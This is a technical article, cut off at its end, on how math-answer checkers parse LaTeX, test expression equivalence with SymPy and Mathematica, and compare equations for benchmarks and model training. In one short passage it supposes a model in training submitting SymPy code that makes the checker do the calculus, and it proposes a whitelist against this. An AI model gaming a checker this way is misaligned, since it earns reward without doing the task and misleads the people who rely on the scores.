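No grammar can resolve every ambiguity, because some notation is itself ambiguous. In *How to parse f(x) as a Function?* (2021), Aaron Meurer, a SymPy developer, gives the example x(y + z), which could mean a function x applied to y + z or the product xy + xz.

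A parser still has to choose. The table shows choices in the tests from an older release of SymPy, so newer versions may differ.

| LaTeX | Possible meanings | Reading in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| `f(x)` | function f of x, or f times x | function |
| `\sin^{-1} a` | arcsin a, or 1/sin a | arcsin a |
| `\log x` | base 10, or natural logarithm | base 10 |
| `\ln xy` | ln(xy), or (ln x) times y | ln(xy) |
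| `x_0` | a variable named x₀, or the value x(0) | one variable |
| `\pi` | the number 3.14159…, or a letter | a letter |
| `a \quad b` | two separate formulas, or a product | a product |

The tests treat θ(x) as a function too, so this parser would probably read a(x+1) as an unknown function a applied to x+1. The checker would then reject ax + a, which is the same expression if a is a number. It also matters whether the parser reads sin⁻¹ as arcsine or 1/sin, because at 0.5 the first is about 0.52 and the second is about 2.09.

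Pair E shows how a parser's wrong choice can make a correct algebra system reject a correct answer. Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer (2026) report in *ASyMOB*, a benchmark of 35,368 symbolic problems, that Mathematica answered one problem with e^((log x − 2 log 2)/2), where the reference was √x/2. The two are equal because Mathematica uses log for the natural logarithm. If a parser reads it as base 10, then at x = 100 the exponent is (2 − 0.602)/2 = 0.699 and the expression is about 2.01, while the reference is 5.

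The letter e causes similar trouble. In *latex parse "e"*, the user subharmony (2020) reported that SymPy's parser treated the e in e^x as an ordinary variable. Meurer called this a bug and suggested replacing the letter with Euler's number after parsing. Without that step, e^((ln x − 2 ln 2)/2) equals √x/2 only when the variable e is 2.718…, so the checker rejects pair E again. According to Hugging Face's *Releases*, Math-Verify 0.4.0 added support for matching the letter e with Euler's number. That helps in most mathematics but could be wrong in physics, where e is often the charge of an electron.

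Missing multiplication signs cause fewer problems in LaTeX than in plain text, because neighbouring letters in LaTeX normally mean a product. By default, SymPy's plain-text parser raises an error on `2x`. Optional settings fill in the missing sign, but if a programmer applies them in the wrong order, `sin 2x` becomes x times sin 2. Commas cause problems in both formats. For example, Kydlíček's parser accepts 1,233 as a number on its own but not inside 1,233x.

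The question is often the best clue to what brackets and lists mean. *MARIO Eval* (Zhang, Li and Fan, 2024) describes a checker that first assigns each answer a type, such as interval, vector or set, and then compares by type. For example, it accepts "5, 3, 2" where the reference is "2, 3, 5" and the question asks for a set. Fixed rules choose the type, and if the comparison fails, a language model reads the question and chooses again. On 5,000 MATH answers, this second attempt raised agreement with human labels from 97.23% to 97.88%. The gain was small, probably because most MATH answers are plain numbers, whose type is obvious.

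Percentages are ambiguous even when the parser reads them correctly. Math-Verify converts them to decimals, whereas the MATH rules delete the percent sign. If a question asks "what percentage?" and the reference is 50, an answer of 50% matches under the MATH rules but becomes 0.5 under conversion and does not match. A checker that converts percentages therefore needs to try both the decimal and the number without its percent sign, or the reference answers need percent signs.

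### Three failures blamed on SymPy

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* prints three pairs of equivalent answers that symbolic checking rejected.

| Case | Reference answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | f(u,v) = 1/(2π) · 1/(1+v²) · e^(−u/2), u > 0, v ∈ ℝ | f(u,v) = 1/(2π(v²+1)) · e^(−u/2) for u > 0, v ∈ ℝ |
| 2 | `-4n\mathrm{i}` | `-4in` |
| 3 | The generating function is 2t²/(1−t²) times the product of 1/(1−tⁿ) over n ≥ 1 | 2t²/(1−t²) times the product of 1/(1−tᵐ) from m = 1 to ∞ |

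Differences in term order are unlikely to have caused the first two cases, though they are part of the explanation given. SymPy normally puts the terms of sums and products into a standard order, and its documentation shows 1 + x and x + 1 comparing as different only when the user turns this reordering off.

The older tests show that the LaTeX parser turns off automatic evaluation, so 1+1 stays a sum of two ones instead of becoming 2. A checker that only compared these raw trees could fail when the same terms appear in a different order. But Math-Verify, which the paper uses as its representative example, matches a + b with b + a and also simplifies the difference between the two expressions, so term order alone shouldn't make it fail.

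In case 1, the conditions after the formula are a more likely cause. The reference has a comma before "u > 0", while the model's answer has a wide space (`\quad`) and the word "for". If normalisation deletes the word, only the space separates e^(−u/2) from u, and in SymPy's tests, `\quad` between two letters is parsed as multiplication. The parser could then produce e^(−u/2) · u > 0, which is an inequality about a different quantity. The e is also upright in the reference and italic in the model's answer, so a parser might treat only one of them as Euler's number.

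In case 2, n times i equals i times n whether i is a letter or the imaginary unit, as long as it means the same thing in both answers. The mismatch could come from reading the upright i and the italic i differently, one as a letter and the other as the imaginary unit. It could also come from extraction. The LaTeX extractor would skip the printed strings because they have no dollar signs, and the plain-text extractor might then find only a fragment, such as −4.

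Case 3 is different because part of the paper's explanation holds up. Changing a product's index from n to m changes its tree but not its value, and simplification may not remove that difference. Parsing could still have failed first, because the reference begins with a sentence and its product has the condition n ≥ 1 with no upper limit. Every product in SymPy's tests has an equals sign below and a limit above.

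These are reconstructions from documentation, and printing the tree that the parser built for each answer would show whether they are correct. If parsing caused the failures in cases 1 and 2, removing the conditions and standardising the constants before parsing would help, but a stronger simplifier wouldn't.

### What to do when parsing fails

When a parser can't read an answer, it usually raises an error, and checkers handle that error differently. *Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 522 university competition problems, uses the strictest rule. After the usual normalising and parsing, its checker simplifies the difference between the two expressions, and it counts any parsing error, unexpected exception or run longer than five seconds as "not equivalent".

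This rule is simple and predictable, but it marks a correct answer wrong if the notation is unusual. Gulati and colleagues reduced this risk by rewriting 221 of the problems to have simpler answers. One problem originally asked which positive integers n have a certain property, and the answer was n = 1 and every n that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 4. The new version asks for the sum of the first k such integers. The answer is 2k² − 4k + 3, which is much easier to parse than a description of remainders.

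Shalyt and colleagues instead use a language model as a second translator. Their pipeline has five steps:

1. The prompt tells the model to finish with "The final answer is:" and a single LaTeX expression between double dollar signs.
2. Search patterns extract that expression. If the phrase is missing, they look for the last box, the last displayed formula or the output of a program. This step succeeded in 98% of cases.
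3. The program removes formatting commands and passes the expression to SymPy's LaTeX parser. In about 9% of cases the parser fails, and Gemini 2.0 Flash translates the LaTeX into SymPy. This step succeeded in 96.1% of cases overall.
4. SymPy simplifies the difference between the answer and the reference. The answer passes if the result is zero, or any constant if the problem is an indefinite integral.
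5. The program also substitutes random numbers for the variables, five times over. The answer passes if the two values differ by less than 0.002% each time. For indefinite integrals, the difference must instead be the same all five times.

An answer counts as correct if it passes either test, since SymPy sometimes fails to simplify a difference that is zero. The last two steps produced a verdict for 97.6% of the answers that reached them. If each success rate is a share of the responses that passed the previous step, about 92% of responses got through the whole pipeline.

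The language model that translates in step 3 receives only the extracted expression and never decides whether an answer is correct. That removes much of the risk in LLM judging. A translation error will usually make a correct answer look wrong, because a random mistake rarely produces exactly the reference formula. The main exception is when the translator repairs invalid LaTeX. If an answer contains `\frac{\sqrt{x}{2}`, with a brace missing, the translator will probably return √x/2. Accepting that repair is reasonable in a benchmark, but in training it would reward invalid LaTeX. The translator doesn't receive the question either, so it can't use it to decide what a(x+1) or log means.

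Shalyt and colleagues leave answers out of their statistics if neither translator could convert them or if neither test could run. This can raise the score. Suppose a checker accepts 60 of 100 answers, rejects 32 and reaches no verdict on 8. The score is 60% under the rule of Gulati and colleagues, but 60/92, or 65%, if the 8 are left out. If the 92 verdicts are right, the true score is between 60% and 68%, so it's best to report the number of missing verdicts alongside the score. Shalyt and colleagues note that untranslatable answers are usually broken or irrelevant, which suggests the true score is nearer the lower end.

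### Wrong trees that raise no error

A parser that returns a tree for the wrong formula is more dangerous than one that raises an error, because an error leaves a record, while later steps can't detect a wrong tree. SymPy's documentation warns that its default LaTeX parser reads `x -` as x without warning, and its older tests list `a +` and `1.1.1` among the strings that the parser should reject but doesn't. If the reference answer is x, a broken formula that begins with x could therefore be marked correct. The old leaderboard grader made a similar mistake when it read a plane's equation as 0.

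The reference answer itself can be faulty. Shalyt and colleagues found that the OlympiadBench benchmark stored the answer √x/2 as `\frac{1}{2}, \sqrt{x}`. The stray comma turns one formula into a list of two, so a symbolic checker would mark every correct answer wrong.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* gives indirect evidence that symbolic checkers accept wrong answers too. Of its 168 labelled disagreements between Math-Verify and o3, o3 was wrong on 10, and people labelled 93 of the pairs as not equivalent. Math-Verify must therefore have accepted at least 83 answers that were not equivalent. This count can't be used to estimate an error rate, because the researchers drew half of their original sample from answers that Math-Verify accepted and o3 rejected. They don't give the causes, but correct algebra on correctly parsed expressions shouldn't produce false matches, so the most likely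 causes are extraction, parsing and loose comparison rules.

Some of these errors are easy to catch. A program can list the letters in the tree and flag any that appear in neither the problem nor the reference, which would often expose an e or i that the parser took for a variable. It can also convert the tree back to LaTeX so someone can compare a sample with the original answers. SymPy's newer LaTeX parser, Lark, raises an error on `x -` and can return every reading of an ambiguous formula, but accepting an answer whenever any reading matches would make the checker more lenient.

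### Asking for SymPy code instead

Another option is to have the model write its final answer as SymPy code. The model then does the translation with the whole problem in context, and it has to write a(x+1) as either the product `a*(x+1)` or a function call. SymPy also distinguishes `asin(x)` from `1/sin(x)` and has its own name for Euler's number, `E`.

Writing an expression as code can also introduce errors. In *Problem with sqrt(-1)*, Ligon (2021) defined j as a variable and typed `2*(4j**2-1)`, meaning 8j² − 2, but left out the multiplication sign between 4 and j. Python reads `4j` as the imaginary number 4i, whose square is −16, so the expression became 2(−16 − 1) = −34 without an error message.

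SymPy's predefined names can clash with ordinary variables in the same way. Its text parser loads all of them by default, including `I` for the imaginary unit. For example, the power lost in a resistor carrying current I is I²R. If a model writes `I**2*R` and the checker uses the defaults, the answer becomes −R. A checker can prevent this by passing the parser a list of the problem's variables, which takes priority over the predefined names.

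Running model-written code is also a security risk. SymPy's text parser uses Python's `eval`, which executes whatever it receives, and the documentation warns against passing unchecked input to the parser. During training, a model could also learn to submit a command that solves the problem, such as `integrate(x**2*exp(x), x)`, so that the checker does the calculus. To prevent both, a checker can allow only numbers, the problem's variables and a short list of functions, and reject everything else before running the code.

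## Testing whether the difference is zero

Once a parser has turned both answers into trees, a computer algebra system can compare their values. Two expressions a and b are equal on a domain exactly when a − b is zero at every point of that domain, so the software only has to decide whether a single expression is always zero, which programmers call a zero test. *Reliability of Checking an Answer Given by a Mathematical Expression* (2016), a study of online learning systems, uses 2ˣ and e^(x ln 2) as an example. Since e^(ln 2) is 2, the second expression equals 2ˣ, and the difference is zero even though the two trees differ.

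The SymPy tutorial page *Gotchas* notes that no program can decide for every expression whether it equals zero. Practical zero tests combine methods that each work on some expressions, and a checker has to distinguish cases where the answers differ from cases where a method could not decide.

### What ==, expand, simplify and equals do

```python
from sympy import symbols, expand, simplify, cos, sin
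x = symbols('x')
a = (x + 1)**2
b = x**2 + 2*x + 1
c = x**2 - 2*x + 1

a == b                 # False
expand(a) == b         # True
simplify(a - b)        # 0
simplify(a - c)        # 4*x
(cos(x)**2 - sin(x)**2).equals(cos(2*x))   # True
```

Here a and b are pair A, while a and c are pair B with the first expression left in brackets. The `==` operator compares only the expression trees, so it returns False for pair A. A True result is reliable because identical trees have identical values, but `==` can return False whether or not the values are equal.

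The `expand` function multiplies out brackets and collects like terms. It turns (x+1)² into the same sum as b, after which `==` returns True.

The `simplify` function tries many kinds of rewriting and returns the simplest form it finds. The SymPy tutorial calls it "entirely heuristical" and warns that it can miss a simplification that another SymPy function would find. For programs, the SymPy manual recommends calling the specific function you need. Its example is

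(x + x²) / (x sin²y + x cos²y)

Here `trigsimp` replaces sin²y + cos²y with 1, which leaves (x² + x)/x, and `cancel` divides out the x to give x + 1.

Simplifying the difference is better than simplifying each answer and comparing the results. Two equivalent answers can end up in different forms that both look simple, but their difference only has to simplify to zero, and matching terms cancel along the way. Gorceix, Le Chenadec and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Mathematical Rules with Large Language Models*, simplify the two expressions separately and compare them, then substitute random numbers if the results don't match.

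The `equals` method also simplifies first and then evaluates numerically, according to a reply in *what does Equal and == do in sympy* (2012), a thread on SymPy's mailing list. If the difference is zero but won't simplify to zero, the method may run for some time and then return None. A result of True can be wrong, because random numerical tests don't prove that two expressions are equal (Meurer, *Mathematical equality of objects or expression in SymPy*).

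### Assumptions about the variables

In pair E, the three steps that turn e^((ln x − 2 ln 2)/2) into √x/2 require x > 0, because otherwise ln x has no real value.

You can give SymPy the assumption by writing `x = symbols('x', positive=True)`. Otherwise SymPy treats x as any complex number and skips simplifications that don't hold in general. *SymPy's Architecture*, from Brown University, shows the effect on pair D. SymPy leaves √(x²) unchanged for an ordinary x but simplifies it to x when you declare x positive, so the difference √(x²) − x becomes 0.

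The verdict on pair D therefore depends on the declaration, which has to come from the problem. Declaring every variable positive helps `simplify`, but it also makes the checker accept √(x²) = x even when the problem allows negative x.

### Canonical forms

A canonical form is a way of writing expressions that makes equivalent expressions identical. If one exists, testing whether an expression is zero only requires rewriting it in that form and checking whether the result is 0.

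Polynomials have such a form, which you get by multiplying out every bracket, collecting like terms and listing them in a fixed order. If any nonzero coefficient is left, the polynomial is not always zero, because a polynomial of degree d in one variable has at most d roots. In pair B, 4x is left, so the two expressions are not equivalent.

Rational functions, which are one polynomial divided by another, are nearly as easy. Diofant's *Simplification*, a manual page for a program derived from SymPy, describes a function that reduces any rational function to a standard fraction p/q with no common factors. For example, it reduces (x³+x²−x−1)/(x²+2x+1) to x − 1, because the numerator is (x+1)²(x−1) and the denominator is (x+1)².

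You can test whether a difference of rational expressions is zero by putting it over a common denominator and expanding the numerator, without cancelling common factors. For example, to compare 1/(x−1) − 1/(x+1) with 2/(x²−1), use the denominator x²−1. The numerator of the difference is (x+1) − (x−1) − 2 = 0, so the two expressions are equal wherever both exist.

Cancelling can change an expression's domain. SymPy doesn't automatically reduce (x²−1)/(x−1) to x+1 because that would lose the condition x ≠ 1, but calling `cancel` does.

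The method also relies on knowing whether each coefficient is zero, which is obvious for fractions but not for every constant. Wolfram Research's *PossibleZeroQ*, a page of the Mathematica documentation, gives the equation

(2 ln 2)x² − (ln 4)x² + x − 1 = 0

The x² terms cancel because ln 4 = 2 ln 2, so the equation is linear and its only solution is x = 1. A program that treated it as quadratic would divide by zero in the quadratic formula.

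Exact methods exist for algebraic numbers, which are roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients. For example, t = √2 + √3 is algebraic because t² = 5 + 2√6, so (t² − 5)² = 24, which gives t⁴ − 10t² + 1 = 0. According to Wolfram Research's *Equal*, Mathematica's ordinary equality test can't prove that √2 + √3 equals the corresponding root of this polynomial, but the function RootReduce can.

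No canonical form covers every answer that mixes powers with logarithms, trigonometric functions and so on. A classic example is Γ(x+1) − xΓ(x), which is always zero because Γ extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole and keeps the rule (n+1)! = (n+1)·n!. The documentation for Wolfram Research's *Simplify* (1988) gives this expression as an example of a "hidden zero" and uses a stronger command, FullSimplify, to recognise it.

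### When the test can't decide

The tools signal failure in different ways, and some don't signal it at all.

| Result | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| `a == b` gives True | equal |
| `a == b` gives False | nothing about the values |
| `simplify(a - b)` gives 0 | equal, except perhaps where a or b is undefined |
| `simplify(a - b)` gives something else | nothing, unless the remainder is clearly not zero, like 4x |
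| `a.equals(b)` gives True | probably equal |
| `a.equals(b)` gives False | not equal |
| `a.equals(b)` gives None | undecided |
| Mathematica's `Equal` stays unevaluated | undecided |
| Mathematica's `PossibleZeroQ` gives True | probably equal |

Mathematica's `Equal` returns the equation unchanged when it can't determine whether the two sides are equal, which can happen even for simple identities. Wolfram Research gives the example of (x+1)² == x²+2x+1 (pair A), which `Equal` leaves unchanged until the user applies `Expand`.

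A harder example in the same documentation is

erf(ln 4 + 2 ln sin(π/8)) − erf(ln(2 − √2))

where erf is a function from statistics. It is zero, since sin²(π/8) = (2 − √2)/4, so the first logarithms add up to ln(4 · (2 − √2)/4) = ln(2 − √2), and both terms are the same. `Equal` leaves the comparison with zero undecided. `PossibleZeroQ` returns True, with a message that it could not rigorously establish that the value is zero.

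Numerical methods can mistake a tiny number for zero. Wolfram Research adds 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ to an expression that equals zero and warns that its default zero test can still return True for the sum. An optional setting uses exact methods when the expression is an algebraic number.

A test that returns only True or False hides undecided cases. Mathematica's older function ZeroQ returned False whenever its built-in transformations didn't reach zero, so False meant only that it had found no proof that the expression was zero. In Python, `if a.equals(b):` has the same problem because it treats None like False. A checker written that way rejects every answer that SymPy can't decide, and its output doesn't show how many there were. The code should test for None separately and record it as "undecided".

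### Evaluating at random points

One point in the domain where two expressions have different values is enough to show that they aren't equivalent, but agreement at a point is much weaker evidence that they are. In pair B, x²+2x+1 and x²−2x+1 both equal 1 at x = 0 but differ everywhere else. The easiest numbers to substitute are often the worst choices, since x, x² and x³ all agree at 0 and 1.

If you know the degree of the polynomials, though, checking a few points can prove that they are equal. A non-zero difference between two quadratics has at most two roots, so two quadratics that agree at three different points are equal. For pair A, both sides give 1, 4 and 9 at x = 0, 1 and 2, which proves they are equal without any algebra.

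With several variables, counting roots no longer works. The polynomial x − y isn't always zero, yet it is zero at infinitely many points, namely wherever x = y. But a random point is still unlikely to be one of them. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma makes this precise. Let f be a non-zero polynomial of total degree d, which is the largest sum of exponents in any one term (x²y³ has degree 5). Choose each variable independently and at random from a finite set S of |S| numbers. Then

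P(f = 0 at the chosen point) ≤ d/|S|

When d = 1 and values are drawn at random from 1,000 numbers, say 0 to 999, the chance of wrongly accepting two expressions as equivalent is at most 1/1,000. Pair B reaches this bound because its difference, 4x, is zero only at x = 0. The difference x − y also reaches it, since x = y in 1,000 of the million possible (x, y) pairs. Testing two independent points reduces the chance to one in a million. If the difference has degree 20, the bound is 2% for one point and 0.02³, or 8 in a million, for three.

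The main benefit of evaluating the difference at a point instead of expanding it is speed. Multiplying out (1+x₁)(1+x₂)…(1+x₃₀) produces 2³⁰ terms, more than a billion, but evaluating the product at one point takes 30 additions and 29 multiplications.

The lemma also works in finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements where arithmetic is exact and numbers stay bounded in size. *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) includes a proof by Google's Gemini that uses the lemma to compare two yes/no functions of n variables. The proof turns each function into a polynomial of degree at most n over a field with at least 2n elements. Testing one random point therefore misses a difference with probability at most 1/2, and testing ten independent points misses it less than once in 1,000 runs.

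The bound holds only for polynomials in exact arithmetic. The function sin(πx) is zero at every whole number, so testing it at whole numbers from 0 to 999 would make it look identical to 0. For such functions, you need to test points that aren't whole numbers, and there is no equally simple guarantee.

*Probabilistic Equivalence Verification Approach for Automatic Mathematical Solution Assessment* (Nguyen, Hui and Fong, 2013) applies random testing to marking students' answers. The method evaluates the student's expression and the standard solution numerically and compares the results. The paper reports that it produces no false negatives, has a small probability of a false positive and outperformed the techniques in Maple and Mathematica. Equivalent expressions agree at every point where both exist, so the method can't produce a false negative as long as rounding errors don't interfere.

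Simplification can therefore show that two answers are equal, but you learn little when `simplify` fails to reduce their difference to zero. Random testing can show that they are different if they clearly disagree at a valid point, but if they agree at every point tested, they are only probably equal.

Davis (2021) argued in *A Flawed Dataset for Symbolic Equation Verification* that testing equations at random points worked well enough to make a neural-network benchmark pointless. Researchers had trained networks to tell true equations from false ones and reported accuracies of about 98%. Davis guessed that a few lines of code testing random points would reach 99.9999%. For example, he disproved sin²(sin x) + cos³(sin x) = 1 by substituting x = 1.6, where the left side is 0.8657. He noted that the method becomes less reliable as expressions grow longer.

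### Tolerances, precision and the choice of points

Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so two equivalent expressions can give slightly different values. A checker allows for this with a tolerance, and there are two kinds. With an absolute tolerance ε, two values u and v match if

|u − v| ≤ ε

With a relative tolerance ρ, they match if

|u − v| ≤ ρ × max(|u|, |v|)

The table applies both kinds, each set to 10⁻⁶, to values where the right verdict is clear.

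| First value | Second value | Should match? | Absolute | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22π⁴ | 2143 | no | no | yes |
| 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | no | yes | no |
| 6.02214076 × 10²³ | 6.02214 × 10²³ | yes, if rounding is allowed | no | yes |
| 10⁻¹⁷, left over from rounding | 0 | yes | yes | no |

The first row is an approximation by the mathematician Ramanujan, which Davis cites as a rare false match. The two numbers differ by less than 3 × 10⁻⁶. How strict an absolute tolerance is depends on the size of the numbers. The limit of 1.0 in Luo and colleagues' prompt, for example, is about 3% of 32 but lets any two probabilities match. A relative tolerance doesn't have this problem, but it can't compare anything with zero, and it can accept the wrong whole number when the numbers are large. A tolerance of 0.01% accepts 10,001 for 10,000.

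A relative tolerance doesn't work for comparing a − b with zero, because zero provides no scale for it. It is better to compare the values of a and b. The SymPy manual gives cos²1 + sin²1 − 1 as an example of a number that SymPy can't reliably compare with others. Its exact value is 0, so all the digits cancel no matter how many the software uses.

Much of the difficulty comes from using one tolerance for two purposes. The first is to accept rounded answers, such as 6.28318 for 2π, and whether to allow them belongs in the specification. The second is to absorb the computer's rounding errors when comparing two exact formulas at a random point. This second tolerance can be tiny if the precision is high. With 30 digits and a relative tolerance of 10⁻²⁰, 22π⁴ and 2143 no longer match.

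High precision also fixes a failure that Davis describes. For x = 10⁹ and y = 10⁻⁹, ordinary floating-point arithmetic makes (x + y) − x equal to 0 instead of y, because x + y has 19 digits and only about 16 are kept. A test at these values would accept the false identity (x + y) − x = 0 and reject the true one, (x + y) − x = y. In SymPy, `evalf(30)` evaluates to 30 digits, but the substituted values should be exact fractions such as 137/100, because a decimal typed into Python also has only about 16 digits.

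Recalculating a small difference with more digits helps show whether it is real, because rounding errors shrink while a real difference stays about the same size. Mathematica's `Equal` raises its precision like this, up to a limit. Wolfram Research gives an example where it fails to detect a difference of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ under the default limit, and suggests raising the limit to 100 extra digits.

The points themselves need some care:

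- Draw them from the domain in the specification, including negative values if it allows them. Pair D agrees at every positive x. If each point is equally likely to be positive or negative, ten points are all positive once in 1,024 tests.
- Use different values for different variables, and avoid 0, 1 and other whole numbers.
- Keep them moderate, for example between 0.5 and 3 in size. At x = 30, both e^(−x²) and e^(−x³) are so small that ordinary arithmetic rounds them to 0, and the two functions appear equal.
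- If only one of the two expressions is undefined at a point, record that separately, because it may be a difference in domain.

Gorceix and colleagues substitute random numbers ten times, require the values to be equal every time, and list no tolerance. This test works if the substituted numbers are integers and the answers are polynomials. With decimals, a rounding error in the last digit could make them reject a correct answer.

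### Growing sets of equivalent forms

*CWM* (2025), a report by Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team on a 32-billion-parameter model for writing code, describes a checker that compares multiple forms of each expression instead of choosing one. It starts with one set containing only the model's answer and another containing only the reference, adds rewritten versions to each, and accepts the answer if the two sets come to share an expression.

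The checker standardises the text, converts Unicode mathematical symbols to LaTeX, normalises the LaTeX, calculates decimal values to a given precision, and simplifies with SymPy. It applies the same steps to each part of a matrix or interval.

For pair A, the process could go like this:

| Step | Set for the answer | Set for the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (x+1)² | x²+2x+1 |
| After expanding | (x+1)², x²+2x+1 | x²+2x+1 |

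The sets now overlap, so the checker accepts. This is less strict than comparing two simplified forms, because it doesn't matter which form `simplify` returns as long as the sets share an element. But a single faulty rewriting rule can cause a false match, and so can rounding. If values are rounded to six decimal places, 355/113 would again match π.

Meta's team also runs Math-Verify and counts an answer as correct if either checker accepts it. The combination misses fewer correct answers than either checker alone, but it accepts every wrong answer that either one accepts. Training covered 278,000 problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct response and −1 for an incorrect one, so a wrong answer accepted by mistake received the same reward as a correct one. The team used only problems with definite, easily checked answers, which should reduce such mistakes. It also used the checker to remove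 duplicates from the training data, by testing whether similar problems had the same answer.

### A recommended order

A good approach is to run the fastest tests first and accept from each only the results it can justify. The time limits below are starting points to adjust on your own data.

| Step | Test | Verdicts it can give | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compare the trees with `==` | equal | under 1 s |
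| 2 | For rational functions, use a common denominator and expand the numerator | equal, not equal | 1 s |
| 3 | Evaluate both answers at ten random points, to 30 digits | not equal | 1 s |
| 4 | Simplify the difference | equal | 5 s |
| 5 | Give up | undecided | none |

SymPy's `is_rational_function` method checks whether an expression is a ratio of polynomials, so it can be used to decide whether step 2 applies. It can miss expressions that need simplifying first. In the SymPy manual, the related method `is_polynomial` returns False for √(y²+2y+1) with y positive, although factorising turns it into y + 1. Missed cases do no harm because they go to step 3. Step 2 is conclusive only when the coefficients are integers or fractions, so anything containing π, logarithms or roots should also go to step 3.

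The checker tests random points before calling `simplify` because most pairs that reach this stage in a hard benchmark probably contain a wrong answer. A wrong answer usually fails at the first point, within milliseconds, whereas `simplify` may use its full five seconds trying to reduce the difference to zero. The checker should run the slow steps in a separate process that it can stop, and record a timeout as "undecided".

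Pairs that agree at all ten points but don't simplify to zero are very likely equal, so a benchmark can reasonably accept them and log them for someone to read. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* instead sends every answer that SymPy doesn't accept to three judges, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and follows the majority. Adding step 3 would filter out most of the wrong answers before they reached the judges, which would remove most opportunities to accept one by mistake.

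Step 2 settles pairs A and B. Step 1 accepts pair D if x is declared positive, but step 3 rejects it at the first negative point if x can be any real number. The expressions in pair E agree at every positive point, so the pair reaches step 4, where the result depends on whether `simplify` can reduce the difference to zero. Pair C can't go through these steps as it stands, because its right-hand sides are a time and an acceleration, and subtracting one from the other tests nothing useful.

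## Comparing equations by isolating a variable

The zero test subtracts one expression from another. An equation states that two expressions are equal, so a checker must convert each equation into a single expression before applying the test. Different conversion methods can give different verdicts on the same pair of answers.

SymPy's `equals` method, used on its own, fails to recognize some equivalent equations. In a question to other programmers, the user smichr showed that it accepts y = x and x = y as equivalent but rejects 2y = x and x/2 = y. It also rejects y = x² + 1/2 and 2y = 2x² + 1, although doubling both sides of the first gives the second.

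### Dropping the left-hand side

The simplest case is an answer of k = 1 where the reference is 1, which Hugging Face's old leaderboard grader marked wrong. Dropping "k =" fixes this if k is only a name for the answer.

Many graders use the length of an equation's left-hand side as a rough test of whether it is a name. These graders are often based on the one for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math models, and ModelScope's *trinity.utils.math_eval_utils* module, for example, is a simplified version of it. When only one of the two answers contains an equals sign, they drop a left-hand side of at most two characters and compare what remains with the other answer.

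| Answer | Reference | Does the rule drop the left side? | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `k = 1` | `1` | yes | equal |
| `2x = 6` | `6` | yes | not equal, since x is 3 |
| `-x = 3` | `3` | yes | not equal, since x is −3 |
| `\theta = 30` | `30` | no | equal |
| `f(x) = x+1` | `x+1` | no | equal |

The rule doesn't distinguish a name from a short formula, and it misses names that take more than two characters to type. A Python file in a public repository, *math utils*, is even looser and accepts an equation as a match for a number whenever the right-hand side equals that number, so 2x + 4y + z = 19 matches 19.

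The checker can more safely decide whether to drop an equation's left-hand side after parsing it. It can drop that side if its tree is a single variable or a function name applied to variables, and if the question asks for that quantity. Otherwise it should keep the whole equation.

### Moving everything to one side

If both answers are equations, a checker can subtract each equation's right-hand side from its left-hand side. This turns y = x² + 1/2 into y − x² − 1/2, the equation's one-sided form, which is zero exactly where the equation holds.

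When each answer has exactly one equals sign, Qwen-style graders subtract the right side of each equation from its left side. They accept if the two results are equal or if one is the negative of the other. Accepting negatives matters for planes, because −34x − 45y + 20z − 100 = 0 and 34x + 45y − 20z + 100 = 0 are the same plane. The method also avoids the MATH rules' false match of x = 5 with y = 5, because x − 5 and y − 5 are different.

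A grader that only checks whether f₁ − f₂ or f₁ + f₂ is always zero will wrongly reject equivalent equations f₁ = 0 and f₂ = 0 if f₁ and f₂ differ by a nonzero constant factor other than 1 or −1. For example, if f₁ = y − x² − 1/2 and f₂ = 2y − 2x² − 1, then f₂ = 2f₁, so the equations are equivalent. But f₁ − f₂ = −f₁ and f₁ + f₂ = 3f₁, and neither is always zero, so the grader rejects the pair even if it simplifies both correctly.

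Oscar Benjamin's reply to smichr removes the factor by making both polynomials monic, which means dividing each by its leading coefficient:

```python
from sympy import symbols, Eq, nsimplify, monic
x, y = symbols('x y')
a = nsimplify(Eq(y, x**2 + 0.5))      # turns 0.5 into 1/2
b = nsimplify(Eq(2*y, 2*x**2 + 1))

monic(a.lhs - a.rhs)    # x**2 - y + 1/2
monic(b.lhs - b.rhs)    # x**2 - y + 1/2
```

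This works for polynomial equations with rational coefficients. Benjamin also warns that moving terms across the equals sign can add a solution. For example, x + 1/x = 1/x has no solution, because x would have to be 0 and 1/0 is undefined. Moving every term to the left side and simplifying gives x = 0, which adds 0 as a solution.

Some systems don't rearrange equations. The quiz software described in Wiris' *Mathematically equal* compares the two left sides and the two right sides separately, so it would reject 2y = 2x² + 1 too. A teacher may want that, but it is much too strict for grading language models.

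### Solving both equations for the same variable

The one-sided forms of pair C, T = 2π√(L/g) and g = 4π²L/T², are T − 2π√(L/g) and g − 4π²L/T². These are not constant multiples of each other, so checking for a constant factor does not show that the equations are equivalent. Variable isolation instead solves both equations for the same variable and runs the zero test on the difference between the two solutions.

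When solved for g, both equations in pair C give g = 4π²L/T², so the difference is 0. Solving the formula for T this way requires squaring it. When solved for T, the formula for T gives only 2π√(L/g), but the formula for g gives both 2π√(L/g) and −2π√(L/g).

One solution doesn't match two, so the checker rejects the pair unless someone has declared T positive, which removes the negative solution.

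The checker needs the declaration that T is positive whether it solves for T or for g, but the algebra shows this only when it solves for T. Suppose the problem allowed negative T. With L = 1 and T = −2, the formula for g gives g = π², or about 9.87. Putting that g back into the formula for T gives +2, not −2, so the equations have different solutions. Squaring T removes its sign, so a checker that solved for g would accept the two equations as equivalent.

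Declaring it in software may not be enough either. Kortemeyer (2012), in *Declarations*, needed to compare students' equations with an instructor's in the online homework system LON-CAPA, using the algebra program Maxima. Richard Fateman told him that Maxima's `solve` command generally ignores declarations, so he would have to filter the solutions separately. Kortemeyer eventually solved both equations and compared the results, and reported that this worked well.

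Villate (2012), in *Equivalences. Re*, wrote the idea as a one-line Maxima function. It accepted these pairs:

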